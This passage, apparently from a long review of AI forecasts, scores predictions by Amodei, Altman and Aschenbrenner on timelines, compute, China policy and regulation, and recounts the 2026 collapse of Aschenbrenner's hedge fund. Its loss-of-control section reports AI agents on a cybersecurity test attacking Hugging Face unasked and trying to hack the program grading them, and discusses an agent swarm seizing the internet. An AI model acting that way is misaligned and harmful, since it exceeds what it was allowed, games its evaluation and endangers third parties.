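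His answer depends on what a task needs besides intelligence. Physicists can't choose between theories without data from a particle accelerator, and greater intelligence doesn't make cells grow faster. But he estimated that about one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, drives more than half of all progress in biology. These discoveries seem to depend on talent, since a few scientists make many of them. He concluded that powerful AI could make them ten times as often, which would fit 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten years. He doubted that 100 years of progress would fit into one year, because experiments take time and some must wait for the results of others.

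He also argued that such discoveries often come later than they could have. He gave the example of CRISPR, which biologists had known about in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn into a tool. This example only partly supports his argument, because some of the delay was a wait for data, which he lists among the limits on intelligence. Biologists only worked out in the 2000s that bacteria use CRISPR against viruses, after they had sequenced enough viruses to make the comparison.

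In January 2026, Amodei turned to the dangers of AI in *The Adolescence of Technology*, which covers AI that escapes human control, biological weapons, dictatorship and mass unemployment. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, Kahn (2026) recommended the essay more for its remedies than its warnings. Three essays on policy followed in June, September and November.

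### The dated claims

Amodei has made some of his firmest predictions outside these essays. In January 2025 he and Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser to Trump, wrote in The Wall Street Journal that by 2027 AI would "likely be smarter than Nobel Prize winners" in most fields of science and engineering (*Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage*, 2025). Two months later, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and perhaps nearly all of it within a year.

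| Author and date | Claim | How he put it | Due | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, September 2024 | Superintelligence in "a few thousand days" | "Possible" | About 2030 to 2035 | Not due |
| Amodei, October 2024 | Powerful AI | "As early as 2026" | No deadline | Not here by his own account in June |
| Amodei, October 2024 | 50 to 100 years of progress in biology | "My guess" | 5 to 10 years after powerful AI | Not due |
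| Amodei and Pottinger, January 2025 | AI smarter than Nobel winners in most sciences | "Likely" | 2027 | Not due |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code | "I think" | September 2025 | Wrong for code in general |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes essentially all code | "May" | March 2026 | Wrong for code in general |
| Altman, June 2025 | AI that finds novel insights | "Likely" | 2026 | Probably right |
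| Altman, June 2025 | Robots that do tasks in the real world | "May" | 2027 | Not due |
| Amodei, January 2026 | AI builds its own successor without help | "May" | 2027 to early 2028 | Not due |
| Amodei, January 2026 | AI disrupts half of entry-level office jobs | "I think" | 2027 to 2031 | Not due |
| Amodei, June 2026 | Powerful AI | "Likely", if scaling continues | Mid-2027 to mid-2028 | Not due |
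| Amodei, September 2026 | A swarm of AI agents could take over the internet | "My worry" | March to September 2027 | Not due |
| Amodei, September 2026 | AI cures most major diseases | "Could" | 2031 to 2036 | Not due |

Few of these claims have reached their target dates. In March 2025, Amodei didn't specify whose code he meant. Fifteen months later, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models were writing "most of the code at major AI companies". That could mean 60% or 95%, and it leaves out code written anywhere else. Altman's prediction about novel insights did better. OpenAI announced in 2026 that one of its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about how fluids move. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (Alberto, 2026) treated this as the best illustration of how far ahead the two leading American companies were.

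Amodei's date for powerful AI has moved slightly later. In 2024 he said it could come as early as 2026, and in January 2025 that it would likely come by 2027. In June 2026 he expected it if AI kept improving at the same rate for "only a year or two longer". These statements aren't directly comparable, because the first gives the earliest date he thought plausible and the others give what he thought likely, and he has never published a median.

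His date for the medical benefits hasn't moved back. In 2024 he imagined achieving his whole list of cures in 7 to 12 years, or between 2031 and 2036. In September 2026 he thought AI could cure most major diseases "in the next 5–10 years", again 2031 to 2036. By his own reasoning, though, those five to ten years start only when powerful AI exists. If that happens between mid-2027 and mid-2028, the cures should come between 2032 and 2038.

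Some of the executives' claims are more specific than those of former staff. Amodei's list of what powerful AI must be able to do is easier to check than Aschenbrenner's "AGI", which has three meanings in the same series of essays, and the prediction about code had a deadline only months away. However, Amodei and Altman express uncertainty with words such as "could" and "likely" rather than ranges, and Amodei's main evidence is that past trends have been smooth. The AI 2027 team published its ranges and its model, which allowed titotal to find mistakes.

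That smoothness depends partly on how progress is described. Amodei wrote in January that behind the public excitement and disappointment there had been a "smooth, unyielding increase" in AI's abilities. Lockwood compared this claim to the way people have reinterpreted Moore's law so that it still holds. No single year can refute the forecast if slowdowns are treated as noise and jumps as evidence of the trend.

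### Loss of control

Altman's essays best fit the stereotype. In *The Gentle Singularity* he proposed solving alignment first, then making superintelligence cheap and widely available. His example of misaligned AI was the social media feed, which keeps people scrolling against their own long-term interests. He didn't discuss what to do if superintelligence arrived before alignment was solved.

The optimism of *Machines of Loving Grace* is easier to defend because Amodei deliberately set the risks aside, so the essay is not his overall forecast. He explained that he usually concentrated on risks because market forces would deliver most of the benefits anyway, and that he wrote the essay to give people something to hope for.

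By September 2026, he could point to a real incident. That July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) stressed that nobody had asked the agents to do this. Some sacrificed themselves so that the group could succeed, and the swarm tried to hack the program that was grading it. The damage was small, but he argued that a more capable swarm with equally bad aims could have caused a catastrophe. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the internet through a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

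Amodei's account is much less detailed than the takeover in AI 2027, but it starts from better evidence. AI 2027 could only guess at the step from flattery to conspiracy, whereas the agents in the Hugging Face incident did cooperate on an attack that nobody had ordered. But an agent that cheats on a test won't necessarily seek power. Amodei also didn't explain how he arrived at 6 to 12 months, and his argument assumes the labs won't make their agents much better behaved in the meantime.

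Amodei remains more hopeful than most people who share his worry. In November, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that with the right choices the risks could become "very small". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Mowshowitz added that Amodei has to believe it, since careful work can justify building superintelligence only if careful work is enough. The criticism is fair, because an extra year or two for alignment research, which Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the danger, helps only if the problem can be solved in about that time. The slowdown ending of AI 2027 makes the even more convenient assumption that OpenBrain needs only a few months.

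### China

Altman doesn't mention China in either essay, although he had argued in *The Washington Post* in July 2024 that democracies must lead in AI. Amodei has written about China since 2024, and his view is very close to Aschenbrenner's. In *Machines of Loving Grace* he proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would secure its chip supply, keep chips from its adversaries and gain a military advantage. The coalition would then share AI's benefits with countries that supported it. Aschenbrenner had proposed much the same bargain four months earlier, and both men compared it to American policy on nuclear power.

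The resemblance grew in June 2026, when Amodei imagined a virtual country of 100 million geniuses, with 10 million assigned to military strategy and another 10 million to making drones. He wrote that an army three years behind in AI might be like medieval swordsmen facing American marines of the Second World War. Aschenbrenner also imagined 100 million AI workers, but his comparison to the Gulf War was more modest. Amodei's comparison equates a three-year lead in AI with about five centuries of weapons development, and he gives no calculation to support it. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reported that he depicted AI as a strategic weapon of nation-states. Anthropic has also used the scenario form. Its *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* argued that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power and should avoid squandering it.

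The idea of a decisive lead predates these essays. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the Biden administration restricted China's access to chips partly because of a belief that the first country to build AGI would gain irreversible dominance. Amodei's further reason for keeping those restrictions is that a lead gives the leader time. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes him as writing in January that China was "several years behind" in producing advanced chips in quantity, and that the critical period would probably fall within those years. If so, American labs could slow down by a year without losing first place. Aschenbrenner had made the same argument with a two-year lead.

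Trying to stay ahead of China makes it harder to include China in a slowdown. Amodei's plan of September 2026 ends with international coordination, but The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also wanted to keep restricting chips and chipmaking equipment, and to stop Chinese companies from copying American models. The Chinese newspaper Global Times, quoted by Alberto, called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American hegemony. Fair or not, a Chinese official could easily read it this way, since Amodei asks China to cooperate on terms that keep it behind. Brundage, who doubted that a lead would help much, would probably expect those terms to fail, and AI 2027 treats the fear of China as part of the danger.

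### What they ask for

Altman mostly asked for more chips and energy. Amodei's requests changed as he became more worried. Through 2025 Anthropic supported laws that make developers disclose their safety procedures. Amodei defended this by arguing that nobody had known exactly what form the risks would take, so detailed rules would probably have required the wrong things. He noted that Anthropic had made that mistake in its own safety policy.

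In June 2026 he thought the risks were clear enough for binding law. He wanted the United States to regulate frontier AI roughly as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Independent testers would examine every model above a certain size for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that failed. He wanted faster approval for technologies that AI helps create, such as drugs. He also proposed wage insurance for people who move to lower-paid jobs and tax incentives for companies that avoid layoffs, with a basic income if the job losses proved permanent. These policies are more specific than those in Aschenbrenner's essays, which propose little for people who lose their jobs.

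Three months later he changed his position and asked for a slowdown. In January he had called it untenable to stop AI or even to slow it substantially, though he thought chip controls might let democracies go slightly slower. Quartz took his thesis to be that nobody inside the race could be trusted to slow it down. He attributed his change of mind to the Hugging Face incident and to AI improving "drastically faster" since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. Both *Situational Awareness* and AI 2027 had predicted this.

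Amodei proposed three steps, which didn't have to happen strictly in order:

1. Each lab gives outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

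The first step closely resembles the audits that Brundage proposed in January. The second addresses Adler's worry about competition between labs. In November Amodei added an outline for legislation that includes "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", meaning limits on how far AI can take over the work of improving AI.

He has not adopted everything his critics wanted. He still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, and in September he said only that companies should take "adequate time" to make their models safe. The AI 2027 team, by contrast, had named a year, 2040. The complaint about vagueness is justified here, because a lab could claim to be pacing itself at almost any speed.

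Amodei also maintains that people who called for a pause in 2023 were wrong at the time. He argues that models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a good argument about laboratory research but a poor one about government, which also needed the time. In June he had complained that Congress can take several years to act, and that even the new efforts were at least a year behind the technology. Legislators who had started in 2023 with a slower technology would have been less far behind, even if they had got some details wrong.

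Mowshowitz complained in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that the January essay was unfair to people more worried than Amodei and lacked a strong call to action. The September essay answers the second complaint better than the first. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expressed support for it, and Altman promised to admit outside evaluators too. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected the slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins".

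### What their companies gain

Altman asked for chips and energy, the things OpenAI most needed to buy. Amodei acknowledged a similar problem in 2024, when he wrote that AI companies can sound like propagandists when they describe amazing benefits. A company that says its product is powerful enough to threaten humanity is also telling investors that the product is powerful, and by 2026 critics suspected that Amodei's warnings were propaganda too.

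The September essay appeared while Anthropic was preparing to go public. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that the company had confidentially submitted a draft filing to regulators. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow, had just had two consecutive profitable quarters, and was boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion. A general slowdown tends to preserve the existing order, which benefits the leader. Karpf agreed that competition was making AI more dangerous, but he objected to letting the industry regulate itself.

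Chip controls also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, and a large company can absorb the cost of mandatory testing more easily than a small one. The company's reputation for caution has commercial value too. Amodei writes that many recruits join because of some responsible practice, and that he tells them to say so to the companies they turned down. This is the "race to the top" that Adler had criticized. Amodei admits that the approach works best when Anthropic leads, and that leading speeds up the field.

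None of this makes his arguments wrong, and some of his requests could hurt Anthropic. A regulator with the power to block unsafe models could block Anthropic's, and in September he acknowledged that the company had had similar but less severe incidents. But the only step he committed to unilaterally was admitting evaluators, which needn't slow Anthropic down. The limits on progress, which would hurt it far more, depend on other companies and governments.

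Former employees have interests too. Aschenbrenner was raising an investment fund that would profit if he was right, and the AI Futures Project owes its prominence to AI 2027. Kokotajlo, though, had risked his OpenAI equity to keep his right to criticize the company. Amodei similarly writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz thinks the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't.

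## Situational Awareness checked against events to late 2026

Most of the forecasts in Aschenbrenner's essays are for 2027 or later, but about a dozen had come due by late 2026. The table gives grades for those and the most important of the rest, based on his own wording and dates.

| Claim | Due | Evidence by late 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| World AI investment of $100–200 billion | 2024 | Nvidia's data-center sales alone were about $115 billion | Met, near the top of the range |
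| Largest cluster has about 100,000 H100s and uses 100 MW | 2024 | xAI's Colossus opened with 100,000 H100s and used about 150 MW | Met |
| OpenAI's revenue reaches a rate of $10 billion a year | Early 2025 | Reached by June 2025 | Missed by a few months |
| Models master the GPQA science questions | One or two model generations | Leading models passed the 80% that PhDs score in their own fields | Met |
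| Nvidia's revenue is over $200 billion | 2025 | About $216 billion in the fiscal year to January 2026 | Met |
| AI outcompetes PhDs in "raw problem-solving smarts" | 2025 or 2026 | True of exams and much of mathematics, unclear elsewhere | Partly met |
| Open models have a much harder time competing | Next few years | Still behind, but close enough to compete | Missed |
| Key breakthroughs leak to China | June 2026 | Chinese labs have similar methods, but theft is unproven | Not checkable |
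| A big technology company earns AI revenue at a rate of $100 billion a year | Mid-2026 | Reports put OpenAI and Anthropic at $65–70 billion in the third quarter | Missed |
| Largest cluster equals about 1 million H100s and uses 1 GW | 2026 | Largest site has about 946 MW | Met |
| World AI investment of $500 billion | 2026 | Four companies planned $725 billion, though not all for AI | Met |
| AI uses power equal to 5% of US generation | 2026 | No reliable total | Not checkable |
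| Washington becomes somber about AGI | 2026 or 2027 | More attention, but the president rejects a slowdown | Not yet due |
| World AI investment of $1 trillion | 2027 | Within reach at recent growth rates | Not yet due |
| Effective compute is 3–6 OOMs above GPT-4's | End of 2027 | Perhaps on trend in mid-2025 | Not yet due |
| AI can do an AI researcher's job | 2027 | Disputed | Not yet due |
| Government AGI project, with merged labs and trillions from Congress | Late 2026 to 2028 | None so far | Not yet due |
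| Largest cluster uses 10 GW | 2028 | Recent growth points to about 5 GW | Not yet due |
| Superintelligence exists | End of the decade | None so far | Not yet due |

### Money, chips and electricity

Aschenbrenner's forecasts were most accurate on company spending. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned capital spending of about $725 billion for 2026, up 77% from 2025, according to Tom's Hardware (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. Some of that pays for warehouses and ordinary servers, but his forecast of $500 billion holds if 69% of it goes to AI, and other companies are spending too. Another 38% increase in 2027 would bring the four companies' capital spending to $1 trillion.

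He was also close on the largest cluster. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (Epoch AI, 2026) put SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee first, at about 946 MW. With Nvidia's current chips, a site that size can do roughly as much computing as a million H100s. However, he was forecasting training clusters, and companies rarely disclose how much of a site they use for one training run.

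The later forecasts in his cluster table look less likely to come true. He expected the largest cluster's power to grow tenfold every two years, doubling about every seven months. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest site's power has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that pace it would reach about 5 GW in 2028 and 26 GW in 2030, compared with his forecasts of 10 GW and 100 GW. Computation may fall less far behind his forecasts than power. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* used newer data and found that a data center of the scale expected for about 2028 could train a model ten times larger than he had estimated.

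Aschenbrenner expected natural gas to power the buildout, and companies have turned to it. Dubach reports that Meta ordered ten gas plants for its planned Hyperion site in Louisiana, and that Microsoft joined Chevron and the investment firm Engine No. 1 in a 5 GW project in West Texas. These projects support Aschenbrenner's choice of fuel more than his choice of gas field, because neither state is near the Marcellus shale around Pennsylvania, which he used for his calculations.

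It is less clear that electricity has been the tightest constraint, as *Situational Awareness* predicted it would be. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* puts power generation at about 7% of a data center's cost, so a company in a hurry can afford to pay double for it. Workers may be scarcer. The 1.2 GW site at Abilene, Texas, has over 5,000 workers, and at that ratio 100 GW would require about 417,000.

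Revenue grew more slowly than Aschenbrenner forecast. Anthropic's had passed a rate of $65 billion a year by the end of July, according to *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (Reuters, 2026). OpenAI's was close to $70 billion a year in late September, according to *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Axios, 2026). Both reports rely on unnamed sources, and a report in August had put OpenAI's at just over $40 billion. OpenAI's revenue has doubled every six or seven months since February 2024, depending on which OpenAI figure is right.

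The six-month doubling that *Situational Awareness* relied on nearly held, but the essay extended it incorrectly. Strict doubling gives only about $50 billion by June 2026. The essay rounded the early 2025 figure up to $10 billion, then allowed too little time for the tenfold increase to $100 billion.

### Two audits

In June 2025, Nathan Delisle published the most careful check of the numbers. He used Aschenbrenner's yearly growth rates to calculate where each quantity should stand by mid-2025, then compared the results with public data. He concluded that investment, chip production and electricity were on schedule, that revenue was several months late, and that the largest confirmed training runs used 100,000 to 150,000 H100s, while the trend implied 300,000.

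Delisle projected training compute by starting from an estimate for GPT-4 and adding half an order of magnitude (OOM) a year. xAI's Grok 3 came out about 0.4 OOMs above that line, and his speculative estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 was about 0.25 OOMs below it. The fit is reasonable, given that most labs no longer publish their training compute.

His estimate of algorithmic progress appears to contain an error. He judged that published improvements since GPT-4 had made training between 3.5 and 10 times as efficient, and he spread this gain over 15 months, which gives 0.4 to 0.8 OOMs a year. But GPT-4 had come out 27 months earlier, which lowers the rate to between 0.2 and 0.4 OOMs a year, less than the 0.5 that Aschenbrenner expected. The labs' unpublished methods could make up the difference, but public data can't show whether they do.

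The verdict on electricity is also too generous. On Aschenbrenner's trend, AI would have used about 3% of American electricity generation by mid-2025. Delisle got close to 3% by including 7 to 9 GW that companies had contracted for or were still building. Without that capacity, his figures come to 4 or 5 GW, or about 1%.

Delisle estimated that AI took 6–7% of the advanced wafers (the silicon discs that chips are cut from) made by TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. He counted the chip target as met, although the trend implied about 14%. His conclusion is more convincing than his calculation, because he probably overestimated TSMC's advanced production. Aschenbrenner put TSMC's capacity at about 4.8 million advanced wafers a year, and the 688,000 AI wafers in Delisle's data are 14% of that.

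*How did Leopold do?* (Harris, 2026) covers more of the essays, but Harris did less of the checking himself. He asked Anthropic's Claude to compare the key claims with evidence available in March 2026, then had Google's Gemini criticize the results twice. He supplied the prompts and framing and credited Claude with the substantive analysis, so his scores are best treated as starting points for further checking.

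In his evaluation, Harris called revenue the clearest miss, since the best figure was $60 billion and the forecast was $100 billion. A reader objected that this was within a factor of two with months still to go, and Harris softened his wording. Another complained that the evaluation had neglected the arms race with China, the center of Aschenbrenner's argument, and Harris added a section on it. The same complaint applies to most scorecards. Many of their points come from spending and chips, which are easy to count, but Aschenbrenner's advice depends on claims about China and superintelligence.

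AGI Friday's *Retrospective Book Review* (2025) describes GPT-4.5, a larger base model, as underwhelming and the reasoning model o3 as a leap. It therefore leaves open whether Aschenbrenner would be vindicated if AI reached his predicted level by the end of 2027 through unhobbling alone. His date would be right, but *Situational Awareness* derives it mainly from growth in effective compute, which excludes unhobbling. The correct date would then be weak evidence that counting OOMs works.

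### Open models, Chinese labs and stolen secrets

Aschenbrenner expected the labs' secrecy to leave open models, which anyone can download, well behind. He wrote that a few American labs would be "way ahead", with an advantage equivalent to having 10 or 100 times as much computation, unless their secrets leaked.

That advantage soon looked smaller. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, which led to a reassessment of assumptions about global competition in AI, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. DeepSeek had improved the model by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and learns from its successes. This raised an early version's score on a hard mathematics contest from 15.6% to 71%. Aschenbrenner had considered reinforcement learning one of the most likely ways past the data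 limit, and so one of the secrets most worth guarding, but DeepSeek published its method.

Open models still trail the best closed ones but have not faded away. Artificial Analysis, which combines many tests into one index, scored Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 in September 2026. Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company, claimed 46 for its open model MiMo-V2.6-Pro, according to SiliconANGLE. The other leading open models also came from Chinese companies. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's answers, may explain some of the open models' performance, but a lead that rivals can copy so cheaply is not the lasting advantage that Aschenbrenner described.

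His two claims about secrecy are hard to refute together, because a continued American lead can be taken as evidence that the labs' secrets were valuable, while China catching up can be explained by leaks. Nobody outside the intelligence services is likely to know whether spies had taken the key methods by June 2026. RAND explains that knowledge of such methods is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads, which makes it much harder to contain than model weights. DeepSeek's researchers could also have worked out much of it themselves.

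Aschenbrenner's criticism of the labs' security holds up better. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* still described AI companies as far from able to keep out a determined state. A group of about 40 people across the industry is working to change this, and one of its leaders said in the talk *Security* that they wanted American labs to have the option of the highest level of protection within three years. Aschenbrenner had wanted a crash program to start in 2024.

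*Situational Awareness* was probably too optimistic about Chinese chips. It argued that China's existing manufacturing process was good enough and that China had a reasonable chance of producing chips at large scale within a few years. A guest on ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* expected no Chinese chip to match the H100 before the last quarter of 2027, five years after Nvidia released it. The guest also said that Nvidia's 2027 chip was projected to have 26 times the performance of Huawei's chip from the same year.

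RealClearMarkets' *The Soaring Cost of America's Failed Export Strategy* (2025), an opinion piece, takes the opposite view. It projects that SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, will process 80,000 advanced wafers a month by 2027, enough for millions of AI chips a year. Both views could be right, since this one is about the number of chips and the other is about the quality of each chip. China has also barred its major technology companies from buying Nvidia's chips, which *High Stakes in the U.S.-China AI Chip Race* interprets as a sign of confidence in domestic chips. It could equally mean that the government wants to guarantee Huawei customers, even if Chinese AI labs suffer in the short run.

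### Whether the political forecasts failed

Dubach (2026) argues in *Leopold Aschenbrenner* that the essays were right about technology and wrong about politics, counting eight technology and infrastructure predictions that had come true by May 2026 and eight political ones that had failed. The failed predictions he lists include a voluntary merger of the labs, trillions of dollars from Congress, a coalition of democracies and tighter export controls. He thinks a story with dates works well for forecasting steady trends, such as spending on chips, and badly for forecasting things that depend on elections and alliances.

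This is plausible, but several of those verdicts are premature. *Situational Awareness*'s chapter *IV. The Project* expects the government project to be underway by "late 26/27/28", and the merger and the money from Congress are part of that project. None of this has happened, and a merger looks unlikely while the labs compete so fiercely, but the deadline is still up to two years away. The evidence on export controls does count against *Situational Awareness*. Washington authorized large sales to the Gulf and retreated from its ban on Nvidia's H20 chip, although the essays praise the existing controls more than they predict new ones.

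The division between technology and politics also depends on how Dubach sorts the claims. He lists AI chips moving to the Gulf among the infrastructure successes, but governments decided where those chips could go. Aschenbrenner was right that American companies would build there, but he failed to persuade anyone to stop it. Dubach also counts as a success the chipmaker AMD's forecast that the market will reach $1 trillion, which agrees with Aschenbrenner's forecast but has not yet come true.

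The US government became involved at about the time Aschenbrenner predicted, which complicates the pattern further. He expected a frightening demonstration, such as an AI "autonomously hacking critical systems", to get Washington's attention. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure, but in September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on superintelligence. In October, Trump put Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force", as Gizmodo reported.

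But its response has little in common with what he predicted. The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, and Associated Press (2026) described it in the headline *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. It is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. Aschenbrenner thought the labs would join a national project about as voluntarily as they had made promises to the White House in 2023, but so far they have only made more promises. The FRONTIER Act would also leave the companies in charge, and he doubted that regulation of this kind could cope with an intelligence explosion.

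The United States and China also agreed in September to hold talks on superintelligence and set up a channel for AI incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026). This doesn't prove Aschenbrenner wrong to call a safety treaty fanciful, since a dialogue is far from a treaty. But he expected the fear of falling behind to overwhelm any attempt at cooperation, and for now the two countries are talking while they compete, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for much of the Cold War.

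His political forecasts were therefore more accurate about the timing of government involvement than about its form. He correctly predicted that superintelligence would become a matter for presidents within a few years, at a time when many people in Washington would have found the word embarrassing. But he missed the possibility that a president could accept its importance and still leave companies to build it.

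### Which successes other people also expected

A correct forecast shows little skill if most informed people would have made it too. By June 2024, Meta had bought 350,000 H100s, so a cluster of 100,000 was an easy prediction. Situational Awareness mentions rumors of a 1 GW cluster in Kuwait with the equivalent of 1.4 million H100s, almost exactly what its table shows for 2026. The rumored site was in the wrong country, but people in the industry were clearly discussing projects of that size. Further benchmark gains were also easy to predict, because models had mastered one benchmark after another and Claude 3 Opus already scored about 60% on GPQA, against 80% for experts.

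His investment forecast was moderately bold. AMD expected a $400 billion market for AI chips by 2027, which he took to imply over $700 billion of total AI spending. His own figure was $1 trillion, about 40% higher. His electricity forecast departed further from accepted opinion, at least outside San Francisco. American utilities had recently raised their five-year forecast of demand growth from 2.6% to 4.7%, but he thought they were still barely accounting for the growth to come.

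The Nvidia forecast is the best evidence of Aschenbrenner's skill. He named a figure and a year, called the analysts' much lower estimate "insane", and was right. But it is one forecast about a company whose data-center sales had just grown about sixfold in a year. It shows that he understood the demand for chips better than Wall Street did, but analysts could have reached the same number without considering an intelligence explosion, by extrapolating from known orders.

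Aschenbrenner's forecast that models would gain much from thinking longer was more original, since he explained the mechanism and its possible value before OpenAI released o1. But he had worked at OpenAI until two months before he published, and people in the field were already discussing the idea. Outsiders can't tell how much he relied on inside information rather than his own reasoning.

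## The Situational Awareness investment fund, 2024 to 2026

In September 2024, three months after his essays came out, Aschenbrenner founded a hedge fund, also called Situational Awareness, to invest based on his forecasts. Hedge funds invest for institutions and wealthy people, and they can borrow to make larger bets or bet that prices will fall. The fund predicts on its website that AI "will be the dominant driver of global market returns over the next decade". An investment of $100 at the start of 2025 was worth about $1,580 by the end of June 2026 and about $520 a month later.

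### Growth to June 2026

Besides the Collison brothers, the early backers included Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub, and the investor Daniel Gross. Carl Shulman, who had been a researcher at another investment fund, co-founded the firm, according to Residual Research's *Inside Situational Awareness LP’s Q4 2025 13F*. Aschenbrenner had never invested professionally.

Accounts differ on how much money the fund started with. Stanciuc (2026), in *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI fund lost most of its value*, gives about $225 million. Aschenbrenner wrote in a November 2026 letter to investors that the fund had launched two years earlier with a little over $100 million, so the larger figure may include money added later. The letter leaked, and Freedom Bunker's *After Losing 65%, Leopold Aschenbrenner Pens 167-Page Letter Predicting Worthless Nvidia* (2026) describes it at length. The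 article mocks Aschenbrenner throughout but concedes that he didn't hide his losses.

Aschenbrenner had predicted huge demand for chips and electricity in his essays, so the fund invested mostly in memory chip makers, companies that rent out data centers, power companies, and bitcoin miners that could switch their sites to AI. It also shorted the stocks of software and outsourcing companies, whose work he expected AI to take over. A short seller sells borrowed shares and must buy them back later, and loses money if the price rises before then.

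*Star AI investor Leopold Aschenbrenner is unwinding trades after steep losses* (Faber, 2026) lists the data center company Nebius and the memory maker Sandisk among the fund's largest holdings in March 2026. Memory companies made up over half of the main portfolio before the crash, according to Asianet Newsable's *Situational Awareness Revives AI Portfolio After Summer Collapse*. Shares in SK Hynix, a Korean memory company, rose sixteenfold after the fund bought them.

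Investors' returns from the fund depended heavily on when they joined. *Von plus 439 auf minus 67 Prozent*, an article on a German investors' site, gives returns after fees of 193% for 2025 and 439% for the first half of 2026. The Straits Times had reported 270% up to the end of May, so the fund must have gained about 46% in June. It then lost 65% in the third quarter but was still up 88.5% for the year to September, according to Dina (2026) in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*.

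| $100 invested at | Worth at end of June 2026 | Worth at end of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | $1,580 | $552 |
| Start of 2026 | $539 | $189 |
| End of June 2026 | $100 | $35 |

### The July crash and the sale to Citadel

The fund entered July with shares worth 1.6 times its investors' money and short positions about equal to that money. During the month, shares of SK Hynix and the Japanese memory maker Kioxia fell 55% to 65%. The short positions were supposed to offset a fall like this. The bet against the memory maker Micron helped, since its shares fell about 30%, but some of the software and outsourcing shares the fund had bet against rose 30% to 50%.

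Aschenbrenner saw no fundamental reason for the crash. Delo's *Nemški genij pri UI izgubil 30 milijard dolarjev* attributes it to fears that the shortage of memory chips would become a glut. The panic did not spread to the whole market. Cassidy (2026) points out in *基金神童折戟对人工智能泡沫意味着什么？*, the Chinese version of his New Yorker column, that the main American share indexes set records in the first week of August.

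By 22 July the fund had lost 31% for the month before fees. Two days later, Aschenbrenner wrote to his investors inviting them to add money on 1 August, calling it "a particularly good time to add funds", according to Freedom Bunker's *How Merciless The Market Is* (2026). Before that date, Goldman Sachs demanded repayment of its loans. Entrepreneur's *This 24-Year-Old Hedge Fund Prodigy Was Called the ‘Nostradamus of AI’* reports that the fund tried to sell about $20 billion of stock in 30 hours. Citadel, Ken Griffin's much larger hedge fund, bought most of it at a discount on 30 July. NDTV Profit's *Gold Is Dead, Nvidia Doomed, Buy The Mona Lisa* puts that sale at roughly $16 billion. Shares the fund had just sold rose by 20% or more the same day.

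The fund nearly lost its stake in Anthropic as well. The Chinese financial reporter 张 reports in *华尔街“AI股神”7月单月亏67%，清仓后致信道歉* that the fund agreed late one night to sell it for $3.5 billion, then pulled out the next morning. By November the stake was worth an estimated $5 billion.

Buchwald (2026), in *Situational Awareness, the hedge fund making headlines, explained*, reports that Aschenbrenner accepted responsibility but also compared what had happened to a "bank run". The comparison is partly fair. Traders who suspect that a large fund will soon have to sell have good reason to sell first, which pushes prices down and makes the forced sale more likely. But the fund was vulnerable to this only because Aschenbrenner had borrowed so much against shares that tended to fall together.

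### The return to the market

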